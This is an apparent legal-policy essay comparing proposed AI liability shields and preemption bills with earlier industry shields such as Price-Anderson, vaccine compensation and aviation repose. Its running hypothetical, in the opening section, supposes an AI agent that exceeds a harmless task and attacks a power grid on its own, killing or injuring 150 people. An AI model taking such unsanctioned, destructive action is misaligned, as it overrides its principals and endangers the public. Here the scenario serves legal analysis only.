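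To compare these proposals, suppose a developer holds back a finished model for six months of safety testing. After the release, a customer gives an agent running the model a harmless task, and the agent breaks into a grid operator's computers without anyone telling it to. A region loses power for three days. The blackout kills or seriously injures 150 people and causes $2 billion of property damage, mostly from fires and frozen pipes. Businesses that suffered no property damage lose another $6 billion in sales.

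Under present law, the injured people, the bereaved families and the property owners could sue the developer for negligence, and in many states for selling a defective product. The six months would help the developer only if they had made the model safer or showed that the developer had been careful. Most of the businesses whose property was undamaged would recover nothing because of the economic loss rule.

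### Immunity for the largest disasters

SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, an Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, would have barred most of these claims. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly, so claims based on carelessness or strict liability would fail. In return, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a summary of its risk assessments at release.

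A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled in one of two ways. Either someone made or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Small changes in the facts of the blackout therefore decide whether the victims can sue.

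| Cause of the blackout | Harm | Immunity under SB 3444? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent attacks the grid on its own | 150 people killed or seriously injured | Yes |
| An agent attacks the grid on its own | 90 people killed or seriously injured, $600 million of property damage | No, the harm is too small |
| A hacker directs the model at each step | 150 people killed or seriously injured | No, a human was in charge |
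| The grid operator's own agent makes an honest mistake | 150 people killed or seriously injured | Probably not, because a person who did the same would usually have committed no crime |

A developer would have to pay for a medium-sized attack but not for a larger one. If an attack had already injured 90 people, the developer would be better off if it injured ten more. Immunity might be defensible for disasters so large that no company could pay for them, but the threshold here was $1 billion, and Trout thought several technology companies could certainly pay $20 billion.

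The conditions would also have been easy to meet. A developer with a suitable protocol could qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose AI, or by letting a federal agency test its models under an agreement with certain terms. OpenAI had already agreed in 2024 to give a federal agency access to its models, and it signed the EU's code of practice in 2025. A developer could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee that its new model would differ materially in risk from one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

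The bill required developers to publish certain documents to receive immunity, but it set no conditions on how quickly they released a model. A developer that delayed a release for six months could still have had no immunity if it had not published the report on its assessments.

OpenAI told *Wired* that the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected to the fault standard. She said that companies engaged in very dangerous activities do not usually escape liability by showing that they lacked a guilty state of mind, and that it would be very hard to prove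 that a developer had intended harm caused by AI. Weil thought the bill demanded very little in exchange for near-total protection, and called it "pretty indefensible".

The bill never left committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that Senator Bill Cunningham filed it in February, that the Senate extended its committee deadline three times, and that it returned to the Assignments Committee, where it had started, on 22 May. Illinois lawmakers passed a different bill, SB 315, which requires large developers to have annual outside audits and report serious safety incidents. The state can enforce it, but McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that it gives private people no right to sue. The victims of the blackout would have to rely on ordinary tort law.

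### Protection for certified or documented models

California's SB 813, which the Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have given developers a safe harbour if a private inspector licensed by the attorney general approved their models. Under an early version, a developer sued for personal injury or property damage could have defended itself by showing that the model was certified at the time of the injury. The policy group Fathom promoted the idea. The bill stalled in the state senate.

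If an inspector had certified the model in the blackout, the early version would have protected the developer against claims by both the families and the property owners. Unlike the Illinois conditions, the certification requirement could reward a developer for slowing down, because an inspector might refuse to certify a model until the developer had tested it for longer. But the reward would depend on the inspector's standards, and inspectors paid by developers have a reason to keep those standards low. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI raised this problem about a different bill, which would not require evaluators to be licensed. He expected them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

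Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use the developers' products to serve clients. To qualify, developers would have to publish the main instructions that govern the model's behaviour and a model card describing how they trained and tested it. They would also have to tell professionals about the product's known limits and failures. Developers would lose the protection if they acted recklessly or failed to update this information within 30 days of finding a serious new type of failure.

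The RISE Act would not apply to an agent that attacked the grid on its own. Suppose instead that a consulting engineer used the model to calculate when the grid's circuit breakers should trip, and a wrong answer let a small fault spread across the region. The developer would be immune, and the victims would have to sue the engineer, or perhaps the grid operator. The usual argument for this rule is that the professional, unlike the developer, can check the answer. But a consulting engineer cannot pay $2 billion, so the rule would leave many victims with a defendant who cannot compensate them.

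A developer would gain nothing under the RISE Act by slowing down. It could even take on more work, because each serious failure its researchers found during the pause would start another 30-day deadline.

### Federal laws that displace state laws

A federal law that preempts state regulation of AI can block victims' claims even if it never mentions victims. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI from a budget bill. A memo published by the Senate Commerce Committee had warned that the ban would block wrongful death suits, because the Supreme Court treats common law and product liability claims as forms of regulation. Whether a preemption clause blocks victims' claims therefore depends on its exact wording.

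Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of a narrower proposal, the Great American AI Act, with four colleagues on 4 June 2026. One of those colleagues, Erin Houchin of Indiana, said that a patchwork of fifty state laws would help China overtake the United States (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Roll Call (2026) reported that the draft's preemption provision had already brought Trahan significant criticism.

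Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." Development means what the developer does before release, including deciding whether the model is safe enough. But the section preserves state laws of general application and any remedy under state common law. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) confirms that the sponsors meant to preserve product liability claims.

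The families in the blackout could therefore still sue and argue that the developer had tested the model badly before releasing it. A state law written specifically for AI would be less secure. If a state made developers strictly liable for harm caused by any model they had not tested in a prescribed way, the developer would argue that the law regulated development, and the victim would argue that it regulated compensation after an accident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* makes a similar point about chatbot laws, some of which may require changes to a model's training or design even though they concern its use by the public.

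The draft does protect auditors from nearly all claims over a catastrophe caused by a model they had audited. Large developers would have to hire these licensed auditors, called independent verification organisations. Claims against an auditor would be allowed only for death or serious physical injury, and claimants would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The property owners could not sue the auditor at all. The drafters took this provision from a law that protects makers of emergency vaccines and medicines, and left in a reference to the "covered countermeasure" that the victim had received.

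Few firms might agree to audit frontier models without protection from victims' lawsuits, since one mistake could bankrupt them. But auditors with that protection have less reason to be strict, and a jury may give an auditor's approval more weight than it deserves. The draft's licensing system would have to keep auditors strict instead.

In July the same lawmakers introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. The House sent it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions no immunity for auditors. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an auditor could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out not to meet the required standard.

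The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: publishing information about catastrophic risks, outside auditing, and reporting incidents. It targets laws such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans. It has no three-year limit and omits the sentence in the June draft that protected common-law remedies, but it preserves "generally applicable laws" and other requirements that do not target AI developers.

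That omission could matter because the ban covers any state "law, regulation, order, or other requirement". In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court decided that a federal law forbidding state "requirements" on cigarette advertising also barred some claims that companies had failed to warn smokers. The Court later interpreted the word similarly in a law on medical devices. A developer could therefore argue that a jury verdict is a "requirement" under the ban.

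In the blackout, the argument would be weak against the main claim, that the developer released a dangerous model, because that claim concerns none of the three areas. It would be stronger against a claim that the developer should have warned grid operators about its test results or hired an outside evaluator. The victims would reply that negligence law applies to everybody and is older than AI, so it doesn't target developers or impose anything new. They have the better argument, but Congress could avoid years of litigation by restoring the missing sentence.

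The FRONTIER Act would also affect how victims prove their case. Very large developers would have to show auditors that each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test resembles the Hand formula but is easier to satisfy. If a model had $500 billion of expected benefits and $50 billion of expected harm, and a $1 million repair would halve the harm, the model would pass the bill's test without the repair, but a jury would probably consider the developer negligent. Courts usually treat obeying a safety statute as evidence of care, not proof, so victims could still win. If the auditor had recommended the repair and the developer had ignored it, the auditor's report would be the victims' best evidence.

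Bullock (2026) argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that the June draft was the best federal framework proposed so far, but that it would do more harm than good as written because of its broad preemption. *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, from the pro-regulation campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed some changes in the July bill but still objected to its preemption clause. These critics mainly worry that preemption would block safety laws meant to prevent accidents. Both texts pose less of a threat to the main legal claims of people already hurt than to those laws.

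### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, it would override state rules on the same three subjects as the FRONTIER Act. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said in a statement reprinted by Mowshowitz that the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability" and that its thresholds for government action would not absolve companies of liability. By his account, the families in the blackout could still sue for damages.

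Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that Anthropic's draft bill would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Only the US Commerce Department could seek a suspension, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Florida's attempt to halt OpenAI's development and Arkansas's demand to stop its tests would probably fail under such a law. After the blackout, a state could seek penalties and the victims could seek compensation, but a state judge might be unable to order the developer to switch the model off.

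Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued that the bill would leave people less protected from catastrophes than they are now. Mowshowitz collected other reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Ramakrishnan called the draft "astonishingly bad", while Bullock thought it a fairly reasonable safety bill but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Bullock also saw reason to limit the executive branch's power to shut models down, since a president might use it against a company he disliked. That is a reason to involve a federal judge, but not to take power away from state judges.

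*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised changes to the bill. Cimino said the company would make clear that states could still regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said that Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to include in the draft, and that Anthropic would explore how the government could adjust the speed of the whole industry. Another Senate draft on catastrophic AI risk comes from John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*.

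### Bills that would make it easier to sue

The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products nationwide. Victims could then sue in federal court over a defective design, an inadequate warning, a broken promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous product. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue. OpenAI could no longer defend against these claims by arguing that ChatGPT is a service.

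The bill could also change the developer's liability for the blackout, because it counts financial injury as harm. The undamaged businesses could argue that the economic loss rule no longer applied and claim their $6 billion. The developer would answer that these losses were too remote to be a proximate result of its design. If the businesses won, the developer's exposure for property and lost sales would rise from about $2 billion to $8 billion, much closer to the harm the model had caused. A six-month delay would help the developer no more than under ordinary product liability.

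Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included similar rules in a much longer draft. Her office's contents page for the draft lists liability for developers and for businesses that deploy AI, a federal right to sue, and limits on contract terms that excuse a company from liability. Foreign developers would have to register an agent in the United States, which would make them easier to sue. Proskauer, a law firm, dates the draft to 18 March 2026 and notes that it differs from the White House's framework on liability and preemption.

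The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points to a clause in Blackburn's draft preserving "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law", although some parts of the draft would override state law. The draft would also fine advanced AI developers at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part in federal evaluations. Taking part would not excuse a developer from paying victims, whereas SB 813 offered developers protection from liability in exchange for inspection.

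Some states have considered similar extensions. The *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), an Illinois bill by Senator Rachel Ventura, sets out product liability claims against developers. Anthropic supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would make developers liable when a model causes a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Weil has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability. The Rhode Island bill of 2025 would have imposed strict liability for some injuries to people who were not using the model, and would have helped the victims of the blackout more than any of the federal proposals.

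### Antitrust claims over an agreed slowdown

The six-month delay could also bring lawsuits from people the blackout did not affect. Competition law would not stop the developer from delaying on its own. But if it agreed on the delay with its rivals, customers could claim that the agreement had deprived them of a better product.

In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and triple damages. Stan reports that the complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses and relies on executives' public statements and press reports. The complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs allege that Amodei's essay was the offer, and they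 treat his request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the plan was legally risky.

The consumers do not allege that the safety worries are fake, and the law does not require them to. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Under that precedent, Amodei could lose even if he is right about the danger.

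The plaintiffs must also offer facts suggesting an agreement, because under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) it is not enough to show that rivals behaved alike. Several executives may praise the same idea without having agreed on anything definite. Each new model the companies release makes a secret limit less plausible. The plaintiffs would also have to estimate what they lost by not having a model that nobody built. An admission that the companies were holding safety talks does not solve these problems unless the talks covered the speed of development.

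American law allows some cooperation on safety. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, though Congress has had to renew it since it first expired in 2025. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1984 requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research against its harms, and partners who notify the government of their project face single instead of triple antitrust damages. Developers could use the 1984 law to run a shared laboratory for testing containment, but it does not cover an agreement to slow their separate research.

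Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan, but a favourable answer would not prevent consumers from suing. The Constitution protects rivals who jointly ask Congress to limit the pace of AI development for everybody. The Supreme Court upheld this kind of joint lobbying in a 1961 case about railroads that had lobbied against truckers. If Congress then set a limit, each company would have to follow it and would need no agreement with the others.

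The Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision, and use them as a defence against antitrust claims, if the president finds a direct threat to national defence. The attorney general must first find that no plan less harmful to competition would work. The government used this power in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate deliveries during the pandemic. No one has tested whether it could justify slower AI development, and Trump has rejected the idea of slowing down.

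The case for an antitrust waiver is that one company's pause may achieve little if its rivals continue, and the threat of triple damages discourages companies from even discussing a joint pause. A statute could allow these discussions only with officials present, require the companies to publish any agreement, and expire after a year. The narrower Banks and Schiff proposal would protect the sharing of certain safety information.

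Ferguson worries that a waiver would protect the leading companies from competition, and there is some historical basis for this worry. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of having agreed for years not to compete in developing pollution-control equipment. The companies settled without admitting it. An agreement about the speed of research can delay safety improvements as easily as it delays dangerous products. A waiver for AI should therefore cover specific limits on capabilities and exclude any limit on safety research. Officials would also need enough access to tell the two kinds of limit apart, which is difficult when the same research makes a model both more capable and easier to control.

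A waiver would not affect the claims of the blackout's victims.

### Shareholders and customers

Shareholders might sue over revenue lost to the delay, but they would rarely win. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess directors who informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and acted in good faith. Even when the Michigan court ordered Ford to pay a larger dividend in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), it refused to stop Henry Ford's plan to expand production, because judges are not business experts.

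Anthropic and OpenAI have extra protection because they are public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires directors of these companies to balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. To challenge that balance, shareholders must hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, at least $2 million worth. Alphabet, Google's parent, is an ordinary corporation, but its directors could argue that avoiding a disaster protects shareholders too.

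Shareholders may have a better claim against a company that moves too fast. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream company after contaminated products killed three people. The board had allegedly made no effort to monitor food safety, the most important risk in its business. Shareholders of a developer whose board had never asked about containment could make the same argument after the blackout.

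A company that slows down also has to be honest with investors about it. If executives promised a new model by March after privately deciding to hold it until September, people who bought shares in the meantime could sue for fraud when the price fell. The rule is stricter for a company that has just sold shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November 2026, because buyers who sue over a false statement in the offering documents do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Announcing the pause and the conditions for ending it removes most of this risk.

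Customers' rights depend on their contracts. A subscriber who pays monthly for whatever model is available has no claim to a newer one. A bank that paid $20 million in advance for a named model by a fixed date could demand its money back and perhaps compensation. Developers can avoid such claims by promising access to their current models and leaving future dates open. A developer that has agreed to pay for computing power also usually owes the money even if it leaves the machines idle.

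Courts generally excuse a party from a contract when a government order makes performance impossible, provided the party did not cause the problem. A developer that chose to wait six months has no such excuse, however good its reasons. If a judge or the Commerce Department had ordered the same delay, the bank might get back its $20 million but would probably not get further compensation.

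## How earlier liability shields worked

Since the 1950s, American lawmakers have limited injury claims against several industries, usually because companies were leaving or refusing to enter a market that the public wanted served. The shields differ most in what companies had to do in return and in who paid the victims.

### Nuclear power

In the 1950s, electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors because a single accident could bankrupt them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the industry owes the public after an accident. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each site must carry as much liability insurance as insurers will sell, now $500 million. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. Including a possible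 5% surcharge, the victims of one accident could receive up to about $16.3 billion. Beyond that the owners owe nothing, and Congress decides whether to pay more.

In return, the owners must waive most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. One federal court hears all the claims, an arrangement that the American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54* defends as a way to pay people faster.

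The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 produced the most claims so far. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers had money ready by the time Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They gave more than 600 individuals and families advances for living expenses and reimbursement for lost wages. They also settled a class action for economic loss, which ordinary tort law often doesn't compensate. The total, including legal costs, was about $71 million. No accident has yet cost enough to require the shared payments.

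A larger accident could exceed the cap. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. Owners would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so they could take more than six years to pay their full shares.

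The economist Anthony Heyes, writing in the magazine *Regulation* (2002), called the cap a subsidy. If the government paid his car insurance, he argued, he would benefit whether or not he crashed. Nobody knows how large the subsidy is. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated it at $60 million a year per reactor before 1982. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment with the same title, concluded that this was four to ten times too high. Heyes later warned against trusting either figure, because both methods inferred the chance of a catastrophe from insurance premiums, and no insurer knew that chance. A government that capped liability for frontier AI would have the same difficulty estimating the size of its subsidy.

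The NRC defended the Act to Congress in 2021, correctly noting that it had operated for more than 60 years at minimal cost to the taxpayer. But the cap matters only in a catastrophe, and there was none in those years.

Heyes also argued that the cap gives owners less reason to prevent the worst accidents. Under the sharing rule, an owner whose reactor melts down pays the same share of the excess as an owner on the other side of the country. But the owner of the damaged reactor also loses it and has to clean up the site, for which the NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance. An AI developer whose agents shut down a power grid has no equivalent loss, because its model and data centres will still work.

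Lawmakers expected the Price-Anderson Act to last ten years, while the nuclear industry was young. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021) reports that the NRC recommended a ten-year extension because new reactor designs were arriving. In 2024 Congress extended the Act by 40 years, to 2065.

### Childhood vaccines

By the mid-1980s, parents were filing more than 200 lawsuits a year over the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two of its three American manufacturers stopped making it, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986 to keep manufacturers in business and compensate injured children.

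Under the Act, a family first brings its claim against the government through a special federal court procedure. It does not have to prove that the vaccine was defective or that anyone was careless. If the injury appears on an official table and began within the listed time, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it. The fund pays for medical care and lost earnings, with up to $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death. It has paid out more than $5 billion since 1988. A family that rejects the result can sue the manufacturer, but only on limited grounds.

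A tax on each dose pays for the fund. The rate is now 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a measles, mumps and rubella dose is taxed $2.25. Congress originally set higher rates for more dangerous vaccines, which gave manufacturers a small reason to develop safer ones. A dose of the combined whooping cough vaccine was taxed $4.56 and a polio dose 29 cents. Congress switched to the flat rate in 1997.

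The Supreme Court interpreted the shield broadly in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures after a vaccination in 1992, when she was six months old. Her parents lost their claim against the fund, then sued the manufacturer, arguing that it could have sold a safer vaccine. The Court held that the Act bars all claims over a vaccine's design. Justice Stephen Breyer agreed in a separate opinion. He relied on the view of the government and the country's paediatricians that design lawsuits could drive manufacturers out of the market again, and doubted that juries would judge vaccine design better than experts.

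Justice Sonia Sotomayor made the strongest criticism in her dissent, arguing that without design lawsuits, nobody has the job of making manufacturers keep up with science. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a vaccine is safe and effective, but not whether the manufacturer could have made a safer one. The history of the whooping cough vaccine does not clearly support either side. American children received a version with fewer side effects in the 1990s, after the Act had removed most of the threat of lawsuits. But Japan had used such a vaccine since 1981, so neither the lawsuits nor the shield brought it to American children quickly.

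### Small aircraft

General aviation means all civilian flying except scheduled airlines, and most of its aircraft are small propeller planes. GAO's *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the industry's spending on claims and legal defence grew from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Shipments fell from about 18,000 aircraft in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986, but people kept suing it over old ones, including one that was 47 years old.

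The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars claims against a manufacturer over an accident that happens more than 18 years after it delivered the aircraft. It covers aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats. A replacement part starts its own 18-year period, so the maker of a new propeller on an old plane can still be liable.

The manufacturers paid nothing into a fund. *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005) defends the law as a fair compromise because the Federal Aviation Administration already supervised aircraft from design to repair, and a defect would probably appear within 18 years. Under one of the Act's exceptions, manufacturers lose the protection if they hide safety information from the regulator. After a 1998 helicopter crash killed four people, a California appeals court let a suit against Bell Helicopter go ahead because the company had not told the regulator about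 at least five military crashes involving the same part.

People on the ground and patients on emergency medical flights can also sue the manufacturer, however old the aircraft is. Unlike pilots, 92% of whom supported the law, they had not agreed to give up their claims. Pilots and ordinary passengers in an old plane could still sue others, such as a careless mechanic, but Helland and Tabarrok, who studied the law's effects, think few recovered their losses that way.

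Production recovered after the law passed. GAO reports that shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000, and that one large manufacturer was defending about 80 lawsuits, down from about 900 in the early 1980s. GAO's experts rated the law the biggest cause of the recovery in manufacturing, but they also credited the strong economy and a new system that let companies buy shares in a business jet. Prices did not fall as hoped, and the average price of a new piston aircraft rose 25% after inflation between 1994 and 1999. GAMA's *Annual Industry Review 2007 Market Outlook*, from the manufacturers' association, forecast that shipments would remain far below the 1978 record.

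Tarry and Truitt (1995), in *Rhetoric and Reality*, warned against using the general aviation industry to test tort reform. They accepted that lawsuits had hurt manufacturers, but argued that the industry's campaign for reform had hidden other causes of its decline, such as interest rates. If the industry recovered, the law might therefore get too much credit.

Surprisingly, accidents became about 11% less likely when owners lost the right to sue the manufacturer, according to Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008). Owners lose that right when a plane turns 18, though its design does not change. Helland and Tabarrok followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and compared planes on either side of the age limit, before and after the 1994 law, allowing for age and model. Owners who had lost the right to sue flew their planes less at night and retired them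 sooner. The effect disappeared when the test was repeated with a made-up law dated 1987. A comparison of only 17- and 19-year-old planes showed a similar fall, but it was not statistically significant. Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post about the published version, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), puts the reduction at 13.6%.

Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that the cost of liability claims also made flying more dangerous by raising the price of new planes, which led people to keep flying old ones. Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing fleet increased the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000.

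These results strongly support a shield, but they depend on who could prevent the accidents. Pilot error causes more than two-thirds of general aviation accidents, and a manufacturer could do little about a plane it had sold 18 years earlier. Helland and Tabarrok therefore measured how users behave without the right to sue, and could not measure whether a shield makes manufacturers careless. An AI developer can still repair an old model on its own servers, so a similar time limit would remove a useful incentive to do so. A company attacked by someone else's agent also cannot make that agent safer, whereas pilots could lower their own risk by flying less at night.

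### Medical devices and drugs

A manufacturer of a high-risk device, such as a heart valve, must usually obtain the FDA's approval before selling it. The review is the agency's most demanding and takes about 1,200 hours on average. Federal device law forbids states to impose safety "requirements" that differ from federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery, the Supreme Court held that this rule bars most state tort claims over devices approved this way.

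Injured patients have no compensation fund and must rely on their own insurance unless the manufacturer broke a federal rule. Justice Antonin Scalia defended the shield by arguing that a jury sees the patient whom a device injured but never meets the patients it saved. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter, replied that Congress had passed the law to protect patients, after a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield had injured thousands of women. She did not believe Congress had meant to take away their right to sue. The shield does not cover the many devices that reach the market through a quicker review because they resemble an older product.

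Drugs also need FDA approval, but the federal law on prescription drugs has no similar clause. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost her forearm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug that entered an artery. The manufacturer argued that the FDA had approved its warning label. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let her keep an award of about $6.7 million, because the company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission. Two years later, the Court barred similar claims against makers of generic drugs, who must copy the original label.

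Government approval of an AI model would therefore not automatically protect its developer. Like Wyeth, a developer can usually add a warning or a safeguard without asking permission. People hurt by the model could probably still sue unless Congress wrote a clause like the one for medical devices or forbade developers to change an approved model.

### Ohio's cybersecurity defence

In 2018 Ohio gave companies a defence against tort claims that poor security had led to a data breach. To use this defence, a company must have and follow a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised standard, such as the framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. How extensive the programme must be depends on the company's size and resources and on how sensitive its data is. When the standard changes, the company has a year to update its programme.

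The law created no compensation fund, so if thieves steal a customer's data from a company that qualifies for the defence, the customer has to rely on contract claims, other statutes or their own insurance. The law does not set a minimum standard, so companies that ignore it lose only the defence.

Ohio's legislators defended the law as a way to encourage better security without requiring it. Utah and Iowa later passed similar laws. Governor Ron DeSantis made the best case against the idea when he vetoed a Florida bill in 2024. He argued that protecting companies for substantially complying with a standard would encourage them to do the minimum. Ohio's conditions are somewhat stricter, since a company has to maintain its programme and follow it.

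There is little evidence on which side is right. Few if any published court decisions have depended on Ohio's defence, and nobody appears to have measured whether it reduced breaches. The security standards Ohio adopted drew on decades of known attacks. No standard for containing AI agents has a comparable record, so a developer could follow one carefully and still lose control of its agents.

### Does liability discourage invention?

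The usual argument for a shield is that the threat of lawsuits keeps useful products from reaching the market. The business scholar Michael Porter wrote in 1990 that American product liability was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation". The best evidence for this comes from Galasso and Luo's 2019 study of medical implants, *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*

In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its product began to break apart inside patients. The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of plastic for each implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost more than $40 million, while DuPont's total revenue from the jaw implants was a few thousand dollars. DuPont and several other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In an industry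 survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers, and most cited fear of lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out the jaw and breast implants that had caused the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. American companies also fell behind foreign ones, which could buy materials abroad more easily. This gap makes it less likely that patents fell because patients stopped wanting implants. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year.

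In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making an implant, and patenting recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo treat the evidence on this recovery as only illustrative. They did not calculate what patients gained from fewer failed implants, so the $4.1 billion is not the net cost of liability.

Their other work suggests the effect is usually smaller. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a large group of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new product in the same category. Competitors in that category slowed down less. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. The companies' applications in other categories were unaffected, and they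 did not patent less. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

Companies are not sued at random, so the economists looked for outside causes of lawsuits. They found that lawsuits fell after *Riegel* for the devices it protected, and that people were more likely to sue when injury reports were public. Both comparisons supported the main result. The second also gives some support to Ramakrishnan's worry that developers who disclose dangers invite lawsuits, though the reports came from doctors as well as manufacturers.

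Two older studies suggest the opposite of Porter's view. Galasso and Luo cite a 1993 study in which large companies that spent more on liability insurance also spent more on research. Their own earlier study found that when states reduced doctors' malpractice liability, inventors patented fewer medical devices, perhaps because doctors had less reason to buy safer ones. But shields can also encourage invention, according to the economist Amy Finkelstein. She studied three policies that increased the use of existing vaccines, including the 1986 fund, and found that companies began about two and a half times as many trials of new vaccines.

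Liability therefore seems most likely to push useful products off the market when a company earns very little from a risky use and could lose a great deal. A developer that sells one general-purpose model to thousands of businesses could be in DuPont's position with a small medical app, and might refuse to supply it. Unlike DuPont, which only made the plastic, the developer would have trained the behaviour that might hurt the patient. Galasso and Luo also found no fall in patents for the plastics, even at DuPont. Suppliers left a legally risky market but did not slow their own research, so lawsuits over particular uses of AI might remove some products without slowing frontier development.

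### Did any shield reward a company for going slower?

None of these shields protected a company because it produced less or worked more slowly. But some made the company pay more, or take on more risk, as it produced more.

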